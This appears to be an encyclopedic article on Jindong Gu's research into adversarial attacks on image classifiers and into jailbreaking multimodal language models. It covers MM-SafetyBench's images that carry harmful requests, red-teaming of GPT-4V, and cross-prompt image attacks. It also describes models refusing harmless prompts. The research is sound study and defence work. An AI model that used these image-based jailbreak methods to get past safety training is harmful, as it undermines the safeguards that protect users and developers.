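# Jindong Gu on the safety and robustness of multimodal foundation models

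## Jindong Gu's career and his early tests of robustness

Jindong Gu is a computer scientist at the University of Oxford and Google. He studies how AI systems that take in or produce images can fail, and what developers can do about it. Since about 2024 he has worked largely on models that combine pictures with text. He co-wrote MM-SafetyBench, a set of test images for models that answer questions about pictures, and surveyed what generative models should and should not produce. His approach dates from his earlier work. Up to 2022 he worked mainly on image classifiers, programs that take a photograph and return a label such as "dog", and in several of those papers he looked for a test that a design with a reputation for robustness would fail.

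### Career

Gu received his doctorate from LMU Munich in 2022, under the machine-learning researcher Volker Tresp. He also worked with the engineering company Siemens. Gu's *Publications* lists eight inventions at Siemens Technology and two US patent applications, both on analysing or checking a classifier's decisions.

Gu's biographies differ slightly on what he did next. According to Universidad Católica San Pablo's *Jindong Gu*, a speaker's page for a summer school in Peru, he was a postdoctoral researcher in Philip Torr's computer-vision group at Oxford in 2023. He also worked in the Gemini Safety team at Google DeepMind (Gemini is Google's main family of AI models) before moving to Google's CAIR team to work on the reliability of AI agents. Gu's *Invited Talks* dates the summer school lecture to August 2025, so he held the CAIR position at that time. University of Oxford's *Jindong Gu*,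 an undated page, lists him as a Senior Researcher in Torr's group and a part-time Faculty Researcher at Google, and doesn't mention DeepMind. It is probably the older of the two pages. The 2023 date for Oxford is also imprecise, since Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, already listed Torr's group as one of his affiliations.

In his thesis, *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2022), Gu argued that neural networks are hard to explain and open to manipulation by attackers for the same reason, which is that they recognise objects by different visual clues from the ones people use. An older method of explaining a network's decisions drew nearly the same heat map whichever class one asked about. To correct this, his work includes a method that finds the pixels counting towards a class such as "zebra" and subtracts those counting towards everything else.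 Further from his main research, dblp's bibliography page, *Jindong Gu*, lists him as fourth of five authors on FedDAT (2024), a method for federated fine-tuning, in which several parties adapt one large model together while each keeps its own data.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked Gu why he cares about the existential safety of AI. In the institute's *Jindong Gu*, he answers that responsible development is "crucial for safeguarding humanity's future" and also discusses public trust, transparency and accountability. He gives responsible text-to-image generation as an example from his own research. His answer is too general to show a worked-out position on extinction. He doesn't describe how AI might destroy or cripple humanity or say how likely that is, and most of the text could equally be a statement on AI ethics.

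### How these models work, and what an attack is

A multimodal language model accepts pictures as well as text and answers in text. Developers usually build one by connecting an existing image encoder to an existing language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its content. A connecting layer converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted picture and the user's question as one sequence and writes its answer piece by piece. The wider term "vision-language model" covers any model trained on images and text together, including ones that only match pictures with captions.

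Before releasing such a model, developers train it to refuse harmful requests and follow their rules, a process called safety alignment. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with a harmful request anyway. If the model also accepts images, an attacker can put the jailbreak in an image as well as in text, and refusals learned on text may not carry over to images.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong or attacker-chosen output. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, set out the usual definition. Take an image x with correct label y, and a model f. The loss L is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker looks for the change δ that does the most damage within a limit ε:

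maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In the most common version of this limit, each pixel value can change by at most ε. A typical ε is 8/255, which means a change of at most 8 on the brightness scale of 0 to 255.

Nobody can try every δ, so attackers climb. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one step:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to δ))

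The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The attacker needs access to the model's internals to compute it. PGD moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss, clips any value that has gone past the limit, and repeats, perhaps ten or a hundred times. (Despite its name, this is gradient ascent, since the loss goes up.) Researchers then report robust accuracy, the share of images the model still gets right under attack.

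A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. There may be no harmful δ within the limit, or there may be one that the search missed because it followed an unhelpful gradient. Much of Gu's early work addresses this ambiguity. He and his co-authors identify what is distinctive about an architecture, adapt the attack to it, and measure again.

### Capsule networks

The standard image classifier of the 2010s was the convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. In 2017 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues proposed an alternative, the capsule network, loosely inspired by the human brain. Its neurons are grouped into capsules, each of which outputs a vector. The vector's length represents confidence that something is present, and its components describe properties such as tilt. Capsules for parts (an eye, a nose) predict the whole they might belong to (a cat),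 and a procedure called dynamic routing then repeatedly gives more weight to the predictions that agree with the emerging result. Many researchers believed that this made the networks more robust.

In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) identified five differences between a capsule network and an ordinary convolutional network: the matrices that produce the votes, the routing, a function that shrinks vectors to lengths below 1, an unusual loss, and an extra network that redraws the input from the capsules. They varied these one at a time. In the main test, they trained each network on plain handwritten digits and tested it on rotated, sheared, rescaled and shifted ones. To keep the comparison fair, they stopped training once a network scored about 99.22% on plain digits.

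The convolutional network from the original capsule paper classified 66% of the distorted digits correctly, and the capsule network 79%. But that convolutional network was weak because it lacked global average pooling, a routine step that averages each filter's response over the whole image so that position matters less. A plain network with pooling reached 94.11% with 5.3 million parameters, compared with the capsule network's 13.5 million. Dynamic routing, which had received much of the credit, lowered a simplified capsule network's score from 93.55% to 90.07%.

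A convolutional network also beat the capsule network on overlapping digits, by 97.11% to 95.18%, but it was a different one, with large filters and no pooling. The pooled network that did so well on distorted digits was clearly worse than the capsule network on overlapping ones, where dynamic routing helped the capsule network. Gu and his co-authors concede that no single convolutional network beat the capsule network on every task. So the title holds in the fairly narrow sense that, for each advantage claimed for capsules, some simple network does better. Someone who wanted one network for all the tasks might still have had a reason to choose capsules. The evidence also comes almost entirely from small images of digits.

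Unlike that study, the vote-attack paper from the same year involved an attacker. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, PGD reduced an ordinary convolutional network to 0% robust accuracy but left a comparable capsule network at 17.3%. Gu and colleagues suspected that the routing was scrambling the gradient, so they aimed PGD at the average of the votes before routing, and the capsule network's robust accuracy fell to 4.83%. On SVHN, photographs of house numbers, it fell from 34.82% to 8.11%.

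The capsule network was still ahead of the convolutional network, but Gu and his colleagues declined to call it more robust because a better attack might close the rest of the gap. Their results for adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, support this caution. After such training on CIFAR10, the capsule network lost its lead, with 43.65% accuracy under the vote attack compared with the convolutional network's 43.91% under PGD.

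### Vision transformers and single patches

By 2021 the vision transformer was the rising alternative to convolutional networks, and many multimodal models now use it as their image encoder. It cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector. Each layer then replaces every patch's vector with a weighted average of all the patches' vectors. The weights, called attention, come from comparing the patches with one another and sum to one. Earlier studies had found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks when noise or an attack covered the whole image. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) asked what happens when only some patches change.

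Published transformers and convolutional networks differ in their training recipes as well as their architecture, and the recipe alone can shift robustness a good deal. To remove this confound, the researchers first retrained two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ResNet18, with exactly the recipe of two transformers of similar size, DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny. DeiT-small and ResNet50 then scored 79.85% and 78.79% on clean images. To test natural corruption, they applied 15 kinds of damage, at the highest severity, to randomly chosen patches out of the 196 in each image. For the attack, they let PGD set the pixels of a few patches to any values, which limited the area it could change but not how much it could change each pixel. The table gives fooling rates, the percentage of images the model first classified correctly but misclassified once patches were changed.

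| Patches changed | ResNet50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 96, natural corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 196 (whole image), natural corruption | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1, adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4, adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

The transformer handles accidental damage to an image better, but it handles deliberate attacks much worse. Altering one patch, about half a percent of the picture, is enough to fool DeiT-small on most images.

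Gu and colleagues attributed both results to attention. A noisy patch gets little attention weight, so it has almost no effect on the network's output. An adversarial patch can get nearly all the weight, which mixes its content into the vector of every other patch. The heat maps in the paper are consistent with this explanation, but comparison with other architectures is better evidence. MLP-Mixer also cuts images into patches but has no attention, and one adversarial patch fooled it only 31.36% of the time, about as often as ResNet50. Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, was as robust as the convolutional networks. To make it harder for one patch to dominate, Gu and colleagues tried dividing the attention scores by a constant greater than 1 before turning them into weights, which makes the weights more even. This improved robustness with little loss of ordinary accuracy,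 though it did almost nothing for Swin, which was less vulnerable to begin with.

Fu and colleagues, in *Patch-Fool* (2022), also found transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks to an attack on patches, but added that the ranking seems to depend on how densely and how strongly the attacker alters each patch. In the results from Gu's group, strength affected the size of the gap but not which model was weaker. When the group limited the change to an imperceptible 8/255, altering a single patch fooled DeiT-small on 4.1% of images and ResNet50 on 2.9%. With the same limit and a square of four patches, the attack fooled DeiT-small on 38.7% and ResNet50 on 20.9%, so the transformer can be much more vulnerable even when nobody can see the change.

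Gu's group found that an adversarial patch works better when it lines up with the grid of squares into which a vision transformer cuts the image, but that alignment is not essential. Moving a finished patch by one pixel left it almost useless, while moving it by a full square preserved some of its effect. Patches optimised from the start for random positions off the grid still fooled DeiT-small 47.9% of the time. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) nevertheless describes the need for exact alignment as a limitation of the earlier attacks. The group's patches hardly worked at all on other images or other models, and Gu later studied this problem of transferability at length.

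### SegPGD: attacking a label for every pixel

A segmentation model gives every pixel its own label, such as "road" or "pedestrian". Self-driving systems and medical imaging use such models. To make the whole output wrong, an attacker has to change a hundred thousand labels or more with one small change to the image, and ordinary PGD is slow at this. Its loss is the average over all pixels, and a pixel that is already mislabeled can keep adding to the loss as its prediction gets worse, so much of the optimization goes toward pixels that are already wrong.

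Gu and colleagues split the loss into two parts and changed the balance between them as the attack proceeds:

loss = (1 − λ) · (loss on correctly labelled pixels) + λ · (loss on wrongly labelled pixels), with λ = (t − 1) / 2T

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At the first step λ is 0, so only the correct pixels count. By the end λ is close to one half, so the two groups count almost equally.

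An example with invented numbers shows the effect. In a ten-step attack, one input value affects three output pixels, one still correct and two already wrong. Raising the value would increase the correct pixel's loss at a rate of 0.4 and reduce each wrong pixel's loss at a rate of 0.3, or 0.6 together. PGD uses only the sign of the sum, which is −0.2.

| Attack and step | λ | From the correct pixel | From the wrong pixels | Sum | Input value moves |
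|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, any step | equal weights | +0.40 | −0.60 | −0.20 | down |
| SegPGD, step 1 | 0 | +0.40 | 0 | +0.40 | up |
| SegPGD, step 6 | 0.25 | +0.30 | −0.15 | +0.15 | up |
| SegPGD, step 10 | 0.45 | +0.22 | −0.27 | −0.05 | down |

Plain PGD lowers the value, making the two wrong pixels more wrong and the correct one safer, while SegPGD raises it and targets the pixel that is still right. In a real attack, the rates change at every step, and a pixel changes group when its label flips. The late shift is needed because some wrong pixels would drift back to the right label if the attack ignored them throughout. In the experiments, a constant λ of 0 did worse than the schedule.

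Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions for each class by their combined area, then averages the results over classes. Scores here are percentages. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, a PSPNet model trained on three-step PGD attacks scored 28.79 against a ten-step PGD attack but only 3.95 against a hundred-step one, so the ten-step test alone would have wrongly suggested that the defence worked.

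SegPGD also helps with defence. Adversarial training must generate new attacks throughout, so it can use only a few steps for each, and three steps of SegPGD do more damage than three of PGD. A PSPNet trained on three-step SegPGD attacks scored 13.04 under the hundred-step PGD test, compared with 3.95 for one trained on PGD attacks, while its score on clean images barely changed (71.01 against 71.28). That is the most favourable comparison in the paper, however. With seven-step attacks in training, the score rose from 22.80 to 23.13 on Cityscapes and from 16.97 to 19.23 on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs.

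In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) introduced attacks stronger than SegPGD, just as Gu's group had improved on PGD. They compared the attacks with an equal budget of 300 steps. On one of their own robust models, with a perturbation limit of 12/255, SegPGD left 45.3% of pixels correct and their combined attack left 28.1%. At 4/255 the two were almost level, so SegPGD overestimates robustness most when larger perturbations are allowed. One of the new attacks counts only the correctly labelled pixels throughout, which is the λ = 0 setting that Gu's group had tried and rejected. It left 31.5% of pixels correct on the same model at 12/255. Croce and colleagues had also improved the search procedure, so the weighting may not explain the whole difference.

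## Images that lead a multimodal model to answer harmful requests

Image classifiers and segmentation models don't refuse requests, so an attacker can only make them produce wrong outputs. With a multimodal language model, an attacker can also try to get it to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found that an ordinary picture was sometimes enough to do this. Gu is the third of six authors on the paper, which appeared at ECCV 2024, a computer-vision conference.

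### The pilot test

The group began with LLaVA-1.5, the leading open multimodal model at the time. They took 300 harmful questions from three scenarios and paired each with two pictures, a relevant one from Google Images and an unrelated one from LLaVA's training data. With unrelated pictures, the attack success rate was about 5.1% for questions on illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech. With relevant pictures, the rate was much higher, even though the text contained the harmful question in both cases.

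Liu and colleagues suspected that the cause was how developers assemble these models. The language model has usually had safety training on text, but developers typically train its connection to the image encoder on data with no safety examples. Under this hypothesis, a relevant picture activates the connection and the model stops detecting that the question is harmful, whereas with an unrelated picture the language model still determines the response and refuses. The pilot compared only the model's answers, so it could not show whether this happens inside the model.

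### What the benchmark measured

To test the effect more widely, the group had GPT-4 write 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios based on the usage policies of OpenAI and Llama 2. Eight scenarios are plainly harmful: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, pornography and privacy violation. Two are political, and three ask for legal, financial or health advice. Each question comes with three images, for a total of 5,040 question-image pairs. The first image is a picture generated by Stable Diffusion from the question's key phrase. The second shows the phrase in black letters on white, and the third puts the picture above the phrase.

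Unlike the pilot, the benchmark also changed the text of the question, replacing the key phrase with a reference to the image.

GPT-4 graded the answers, and in a manual check its grading was about as good as that of three engineers. The group recorded both the attack success rate and the refusal rate. The standard for a safe answer depends on the scenario. The model should give no opinion on a political question, and it should include a disclaimer and a risk warning when asked for advice. LLaVA-1.5 usually fell short of those two standards, even without an image. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over scenarios, for the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, which has 7 billion parameters.

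| Scenarios | Text only | Generated picture | Written phrase | Picture and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 41.0% | 45.4% | 71.5% | 72.1% |
| 8 plainly harmful | 11.4% | 16.1% | 55.2% | 55.6% |
| 5 political or advice | 88.4% | 92.2% | 97.6% | 98.6% |

The overall rate rose from 41.0% to 72.1%, but the increase varied widely by scenario. The model was already failing on politics and advice, so images could add little there. The rate rose almost fivefold on the plainly harmful scenarios. It went from 5.3% to 77.3% for illegal activity, but only from 3.0% to 15.6% for economic harm.

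Nearly all of the increase comes from the written phrase. A generated picture alone raises the average for the harmful scenarios by less than five percentage points, and adding a picture to the phrase makes almost no difference. On the larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, a picture alone raises the average from 15.6% to 16.1%.

This result fits the hypothesis poorly. If a relevant picture were enough to make the model answer harmful requests, the generated pictures should have had a much larger effect. A simpler explanation is that LLaVA-1.5 had learned to refuse requests with harmful words in the text, and the benchmark moved those words into the image, where the model could still read them.

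But the weak result for pictures isn't clean evidence for the simpler explanation either, because the harmful words had been removed from the text in that condition too. Often the picture probably failed to convey the request. Tax evasion, for example, is hard to draw. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) screened the benchmark's generated-picture pairs for reuse and kept only the 430 that conveyed the danger, though part of the reduction is probably because its categories leave out legal, financial and health advice. A model that gets a vague picture and a harmless sentence may give a harmless answer without noticing any danger.

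So the benchmark can't distinguish between the two explanations. That would have required another condition that paired the full harmful question in text with a generated picture. The pilot is closer to that condition and is the better evidence for the hypothesis, but it covered only one model and 300 questions.

### Models that were safe by accident

The group tested 12 open models, including MiniGPT-4, CogVLM, IDEFICS and Qwen-VL. Some had low attack success rates only because they misread the lettering, misinterpreted the picture or ignored the instruction. A model asked for help with something harmful might just describe the image. IDEFICS's responses were safe because they were irrelevant, while LLaVA-1.5 interpreted the requests correctly and seldom refused them.

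A model that recognises harmful requests should have a low attack success rate and a high refusal rate, but none of the 12 models had both. A model can therefore become less safe by getting better at reading images if its safety training does not improve as well.

Liu and colleagues also tried a simple defence, adding a short instruction before each question that told the model to refuse anything unsafe and explain why. On a small version of the benchmark, with 168 questions, this cut the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5 from about 77% to 15%. The model evidently had some ability to recognise these requests that it did not use without the instruction. Other models improved less, which the group attributed to their weaker understanding of instructions. The benchmark consists of requests that call for refusal or caution, so this test could not measure how many harmless questions the instruction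 would make a model reject.

### Red-teaming GPT-4V

All 12 of those models were open. A few months later, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) included OpenAI's commercial models in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, on which Gu was corresponding author. They collected 1,445 harmful questions under 11 safety policies and tried 29 text-based and 3 image-based jailbreaks on 11 models. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, judged whether the answers were harmful.

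The FigStep image attack puts the harmful request in the picture as text, much as MM-SafetyBench does with its key phrase. The other two image attacks leave the question in the text prompt and add a disturbance to the image. The researchers computed both disturbances on MiniGPT-4 and then tried them on every model. The table gives the share of harmful answers, with the stronger of the two disturbances in the last column.

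| Model | No attack | Request written in image | Disturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.7% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| Fuyu | 8.7% | 34.9% | 6.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.9% | 25.9% | 17.1% |
| CogVLM | 7.0% | 16.4% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4% | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4V | 0% | 0.07% | 0% |

On GPT-4V, the most successful image attack got one harmful answer out of 1,445. The perturbed images worked well only on MiniGPT-4, the model they were made for. Chen and colleagues attribute the images' failure on GPT-4V to the harmful question remaining in the text, where the model can detect it. That can't explain why FigStep failed, because FigStep removes the harmful content from the text. OpenAI's safeguards must also have covered writing inside images.

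Images were therefore not the weak point of this model, at least against three known attacks. The text attack GCG did slightly better on GPT-4, at 2.39%. Gu also co-authored I-GCG, a paper on making automated jailbreaks of language models more effective. The two studies suggest that accepting images opens a gap in a model's safety alignment when developers leave images out of the safety training, and that developers can close much of this gap. The figures are out of date, since newer models have replaced all those the two groups tested.

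### Does the text give the danger away?

In *VLSBench* (2024, published at ACL 2025), Hu, Liu and colleagues argued that many benchmarks for this gap are flawed because the question already describes the danger in the picture. They call this visual safety information leakage. A model can refuse based on the text alone, so a good score is weak evidence that it understands the text and image together.

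To measure it, they had a safety classifier judge the image-text pairs in four benchmarks, first with the image and then from the text alone. The share it marked harmful differed by less than one percentage point on all four. With GPT-4o as the judge, the difference was at most about five points. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on text alone was also enough for it to do well on such tests, with 96.4% safe answers on FigStep's question set and 99.6% on another benchmark, VLSafe.

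They then built a benchmark of 2,241 image-text pairs in which the text is harmless by itself and becomes dangerous only when combined with the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 6.6% of these safely and GPT-4o 21.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 94.7% safely. On this benchmark, text-only training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score only to 14.0%, while the best method using image-text pairs reached 35.5%.

Hu and colleagues say that MM-SafetyBench, which was not one of the four benchmarks, has less leakage and that its text is safe. Their rerun on LLaVA-1.5-7B also reproduced the original pattern. The model answered safely 46.3% of the time with text only, 45.2% with a generated picture and 19.7% with a written phrase. With picture and phrase together, text-only safety training raised safe answers from 20.1% to 52.9%, and training on image-text pairs raised them to 90.9%. Hu and colleagues explain the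 gap between the two training methods by the benchmark's questions, which share a stock phrasing about what "the image shows" that never occurs in the text-only training data. A gap that large would also be expected if the image connection needs its own safety training.

The pilot test leaks in their sense, since the harmful question is in the text. The leak is useful in this test because the text reveals the danger equally with both pictures, so any difference in the answers must come from the picture.

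### Current models

By 2026 researchers had begun to separate the factors that the 2023 benchmark had changed together. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of framing the request, five kinds of relevant picture and two ways of delivering the instruction (as text or as writing in an image). It tested 16 models on the resulting 16,320 cases.

The framing of the request mattered most. Relevant pictures also raised attack success, as in Gu's pilot. Among pictures, identity credentials and authorisation documents had the strongest effects, which suggests that the models treated them as a sign of permission. An image connection without safety training would not by itself explain why a badge works better than other relevant pictures. Writing the instruction in an image, which accounted for most of the attack success in MM-SafetyBench, no longer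 helped consistently. Average attack success ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V, though GPT-5 was also the judge, so its own score may be less reliable.

Smaller open models still fail the original test, MM-SafetyBench. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured attack success rates of 43.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 68.7% for Gemma-3-12B. In their own pilot study, a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the danger was in the text and to 53.3% when it was in the image.

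They also looked inside the models, which the 2023 study had not done. In the layers that govern refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while the dangerous parts of an image received only 3.0% of the attention to the image. In 63% of the failures they inspected, the model had recognized the risky content but still treated the request as safe. For example, it might identify a firearm and then explain how to swap its parts. This is close to Liu and colleagues' guess that a model's recognition of images is poorly connected to what it has learned to refuse. The work also supports the simpler explanation, because explicit harmful wording made the model much more prone to refuse when the image and intent stayed the same.

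Shi and colleagues tested 17 models. The safest, Qwen3-VL-235B, gave harmful answers in 11.3% of cases, and the least safe, DeepSeek-VL2, did so in 55.6%. Models that reasoned step by step before answering were often less safe. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, gave harmful answers in 15.3% of cases.

*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models without an attacker. In its 195 everyday conversations, a well-meaning user runs into a hidden hazard, such as a cutting board that held raw chicken a few messages earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 handled 92.7% of them safely and GPT-6 Sol 92.5%, while Qwen3-VL-8B managed 2.9%. When written descriptions replaced the pictures, 14 of the 16 models became safer, one of them by 30.6 points, and GPT-6 Sol's score stayed the same. Most models, then, still handle a danger less safely when it appears in a picture than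 when it is described in words.

Benchmark design also remains a problem. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) audited five benchmarks in which safety is supposed to depend on the image and the request together. In each one, a simple classifier could predict many of the answers from the images alone. When they paired harmless and harmful prompts with identical photographs, the text alone was enough to tell the cases apart. A classifier that saw a blank grey canvas instead of the photograph still ranked a harmful case above a harmless one about 96% of the time. The audit did not include MM-SafetyBench, but its result broadens Hu and colleagues' objection, because removing the danger from the text is not enough if the answer can then be predicted from the image alone.

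### An image as a defence

Gu's later work also uses images to protect models. *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025), on which Gu is one of two corresponding authors, describes an attempt to make models resist jailbreaks without rejecting harmless questions that only sound dangerous. In one example of such a rejection, a model declines to give Minnie Mouse's home address on the grounds that it has no access to private information.

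They first added a blank white image to text prompts for LLaVA-1.6. Refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts fell from 14.8% to 10.5%, but refusals of jailbreak prompts rose from 36.7% to 45.3%. An image can evidently make a model either more careful or less careful, which fits the 2023 finding that the image's content matters.

The researchers then optimised the image. Starting from a plain picture, they repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce

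loss = λ₁ · (loss on refusing jailbreaks) + λ₂ · (loss on answering harmless prompts), with λ₁ + λ₂ = 1

Each part of the loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired reply. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the operator attaches the finished image to incoming prompts. The method uses the same gradient search as Gu's early attacks, but for the opposite goal. Because changing the image takes few resources, Xia and colleagues suggest making a different image for each set of safety rules.

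The table shows refusal rates with and without the image, on prompts from sets not used in the optimisation. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a set of safe questions with alarming wording.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | 14.0% → 2.0% | 55.0% → 76.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 27.2% → 5.6% | 88.0% → 89.0% |
| InternVL2.5 | 20.0% → 0.8% | 91.5% → 91.5% |

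Needless refusals fell sharply on all three models. Resistance to the held-out jailbreaks improved clearly only on LLaVA, which had been the weakest, so for the other two models the image mainly reduces needless refusals. Making the image requires access to the model's gradients, and Xia and colleagues expect little benefit on models that make little use of images.

The attacker supplies the picture in MM-SafetyBench but not in this test, where all the jailbreaks were text prompts. For requests that come with their own picture, the researchers computed one faint pattern to add to any image. It cut needless refusals of such requests from 14.7% to 0.3% for LLaVA and from 12.1% to zero for Qwen2-VL. They measured this only on harmless requests, and it remains open whether the pattern would stop a model from obeying a harmful phrase written in the picture.

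## Altered images that mislead vision-language models

An altered image made for one model may fail on others, as most did in the GPT-4V red-teaming study. Outsiders can't compute gradients on a commercial model, so the danger of such images depends on transferability, the degree to which an adversarial example made for one model, prompt or task also works on another. Gu has surveyed this subject and helped measure how often transfer happens. He also co-wrote three attacks on multimodal models. One forces a model to give the same answer to many questions, another cuts off its reasoning, and the third makes its answers very long.

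### Why adversarial examples transfer

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker computes the altered image on a surrogate, a model whose internals they can see, and then tries it on the target. The usual measure is the fooling rate, the percentage of images that fool the target out of those that fool the surrogate. If 1,000 images fool the surrogate and 400 of those also fool the target, the fooling rate is 40%.

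The survey collects several explanations of transfer, and more than one may be true. Networks may rely on patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change can disturb. Two networks trained on similar images would then learn similar patterns, so one change could fool both. Gu's thesis contains a similar argument. A geometric explanation is based on the observation that the images that fool a model lie in connected regions, which can overlap with another model's. Other researchers stress how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. Researchers have proved that shared directions of attack exist, but only for simple networks.

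Most methods for improving transfer treat failure as overfitting, meaning that the change δ exploits quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. A common remedy is to make the attack work on many versions of the image at once:

maximise the average of L(f(T(x + δ)), y) over random transformations T, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the surrogate, and T might resize the image or shift it by a few pixels. Other methods use momentum from earlier steps of the search, change the loss, alter how gradients flow through the surrogate, or attack several surrogates together. A separate group of methods trains a second network to produce the altered image in a single pass.

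### How often transfer happens

Researchers had mostly tested how well these methods transfer attacks between convolutional networks, which resemble one another. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, reran 12 attacks on 18 models of four kinds. The models were convolutional networks, vision transformers, spiking networks (whose units send discrete pulses) and dynamic networks (which adjust how much of an image they process). Gu is joint first author. The table gives fooling rates for attacks computed on ResNet50, a convolutional network, with a limit of 16/255. The last two columns show methods that change how the gradient flows through the surrogate.

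| Target | PGD | Skip-connection gradients | Linear backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 (convolutional) | 49.0% | 84.6% | 92.9% |
| InceptionV3 (convolutional) | 12.2% | 42.5% | 55.6% |
| VGG16 (spiking version) | 44.1% | 73.8% | 84.3% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 2.3% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 1.0% | 4.8% | 2.7% |

One attack fools DenseNet121 more than 90% of the time but a mid-sized transformer less than 10% of the time. Linear backpropagation works better against convolutional networks and skip-connection gradients work better against transformers, so testing only one kind of target could have made either method look better overall. Many multimodal models use a transformer to encode images, so the lower rows are more relevant here.

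Yu and colleagues proposed stricter tests, including one in which an image counts only if it fools all 18 models. The best attack, which used random resizing on a vision transformer, succeeded with 5.56% of images. No method exceeded 1.22% when the images were made using ResNet50. They write in the abstract that no single adversarial example transfers to all popular models, which is slightly too strong because a few images did fool all 18. Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label had fooling rates near zero for most models and methods.

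### One image for many questions

An attacker who alters an image doesn't know what a user will ask a multimodal model about it. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to alter an image so that the model gives the same wrong answer whatever the user asks. Gu is joint first and corresponding author. In the main experiments, the target answer was "unknown", and an attack counted as a success only if the model's output matched it exactly.

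An image optimised with a single question usually fails with others. Optimising with several questions helps, but the benefit of adding more levels off at about ten. Luo and colleagues therefore made the existing questions harder during the search. Their method, the Cross-Prompt Attack or CroPA, solves

min over δ₁, max over δ₂, of L(f(image + δ₁, prompt + δ₂), "unknown")

The loss L is low when the model is likely to answer "unknown". At each step, the search takes one of the prompts and adjusts the image to lower the loss. Every few steps, it also adjusts the prompt to raise the loss, which makes the model less likely to answer "unknown". Later changes to the image then have to counteract this effect. The prompt changes apply to the vectors that represent the words, so they don't produce new wording. After the search, the researchers discard the prompt changes and test the altered image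 with ordinary questions.

The table shows attack success rates on OpenFlamingo, an open multimodal model with 9 billion parameters.

| Task | One prompt | Ten prompts | CroPA with ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 24% | 67% | 92% |
| Questions about the particular image | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| Classification | 21% | 64% | 70% |
| Captioning | 5% | 31% | 34% |
| Average | 22% | 62% | 74% |

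Most of the improvement comes from using ten prompts instead of one. The opposed updates add 12 points on average and 25 on general questions. They help more with some other target answers. For example, they raise the average for "not sure" from 31% to 55%.

Luo and colleagues also examined the altered prompts to see why the method works. Their vectors had moved well away from those of ordinary prompts, but the nearest word to each was still the original one. The search had found vectors between those of words, which no written question can produce. This may be why adding more written questions can't replace the search.

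The attack transfers across questions but hardly across models. Its success rate was about 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, two open models, and near zero on models with a very different architecture. The rate was also near zero when the researchers applied the same change to other pictures.

Someone could use the method for protection, by altering a personal photograph so that a model answers "unknown" when a stranger asks it for an address. Gu's slides for a talk, *Responsible Generative AI*, list the paper under solving known risks rather than identifying new ones. Poor transfer between models is a serious obstacle to this protective use, though, because the owner of a photograph doesn't know which model the stranger will use, whereas an attacker can often choose a target and prepare for it.

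Luo and colleagues also made the model output words such as "bomb", which they relate to jailbreaks. The link is fairly weak, since printing one alarming word doesn't help anyone do harm.

### Does reasoning protect a model?

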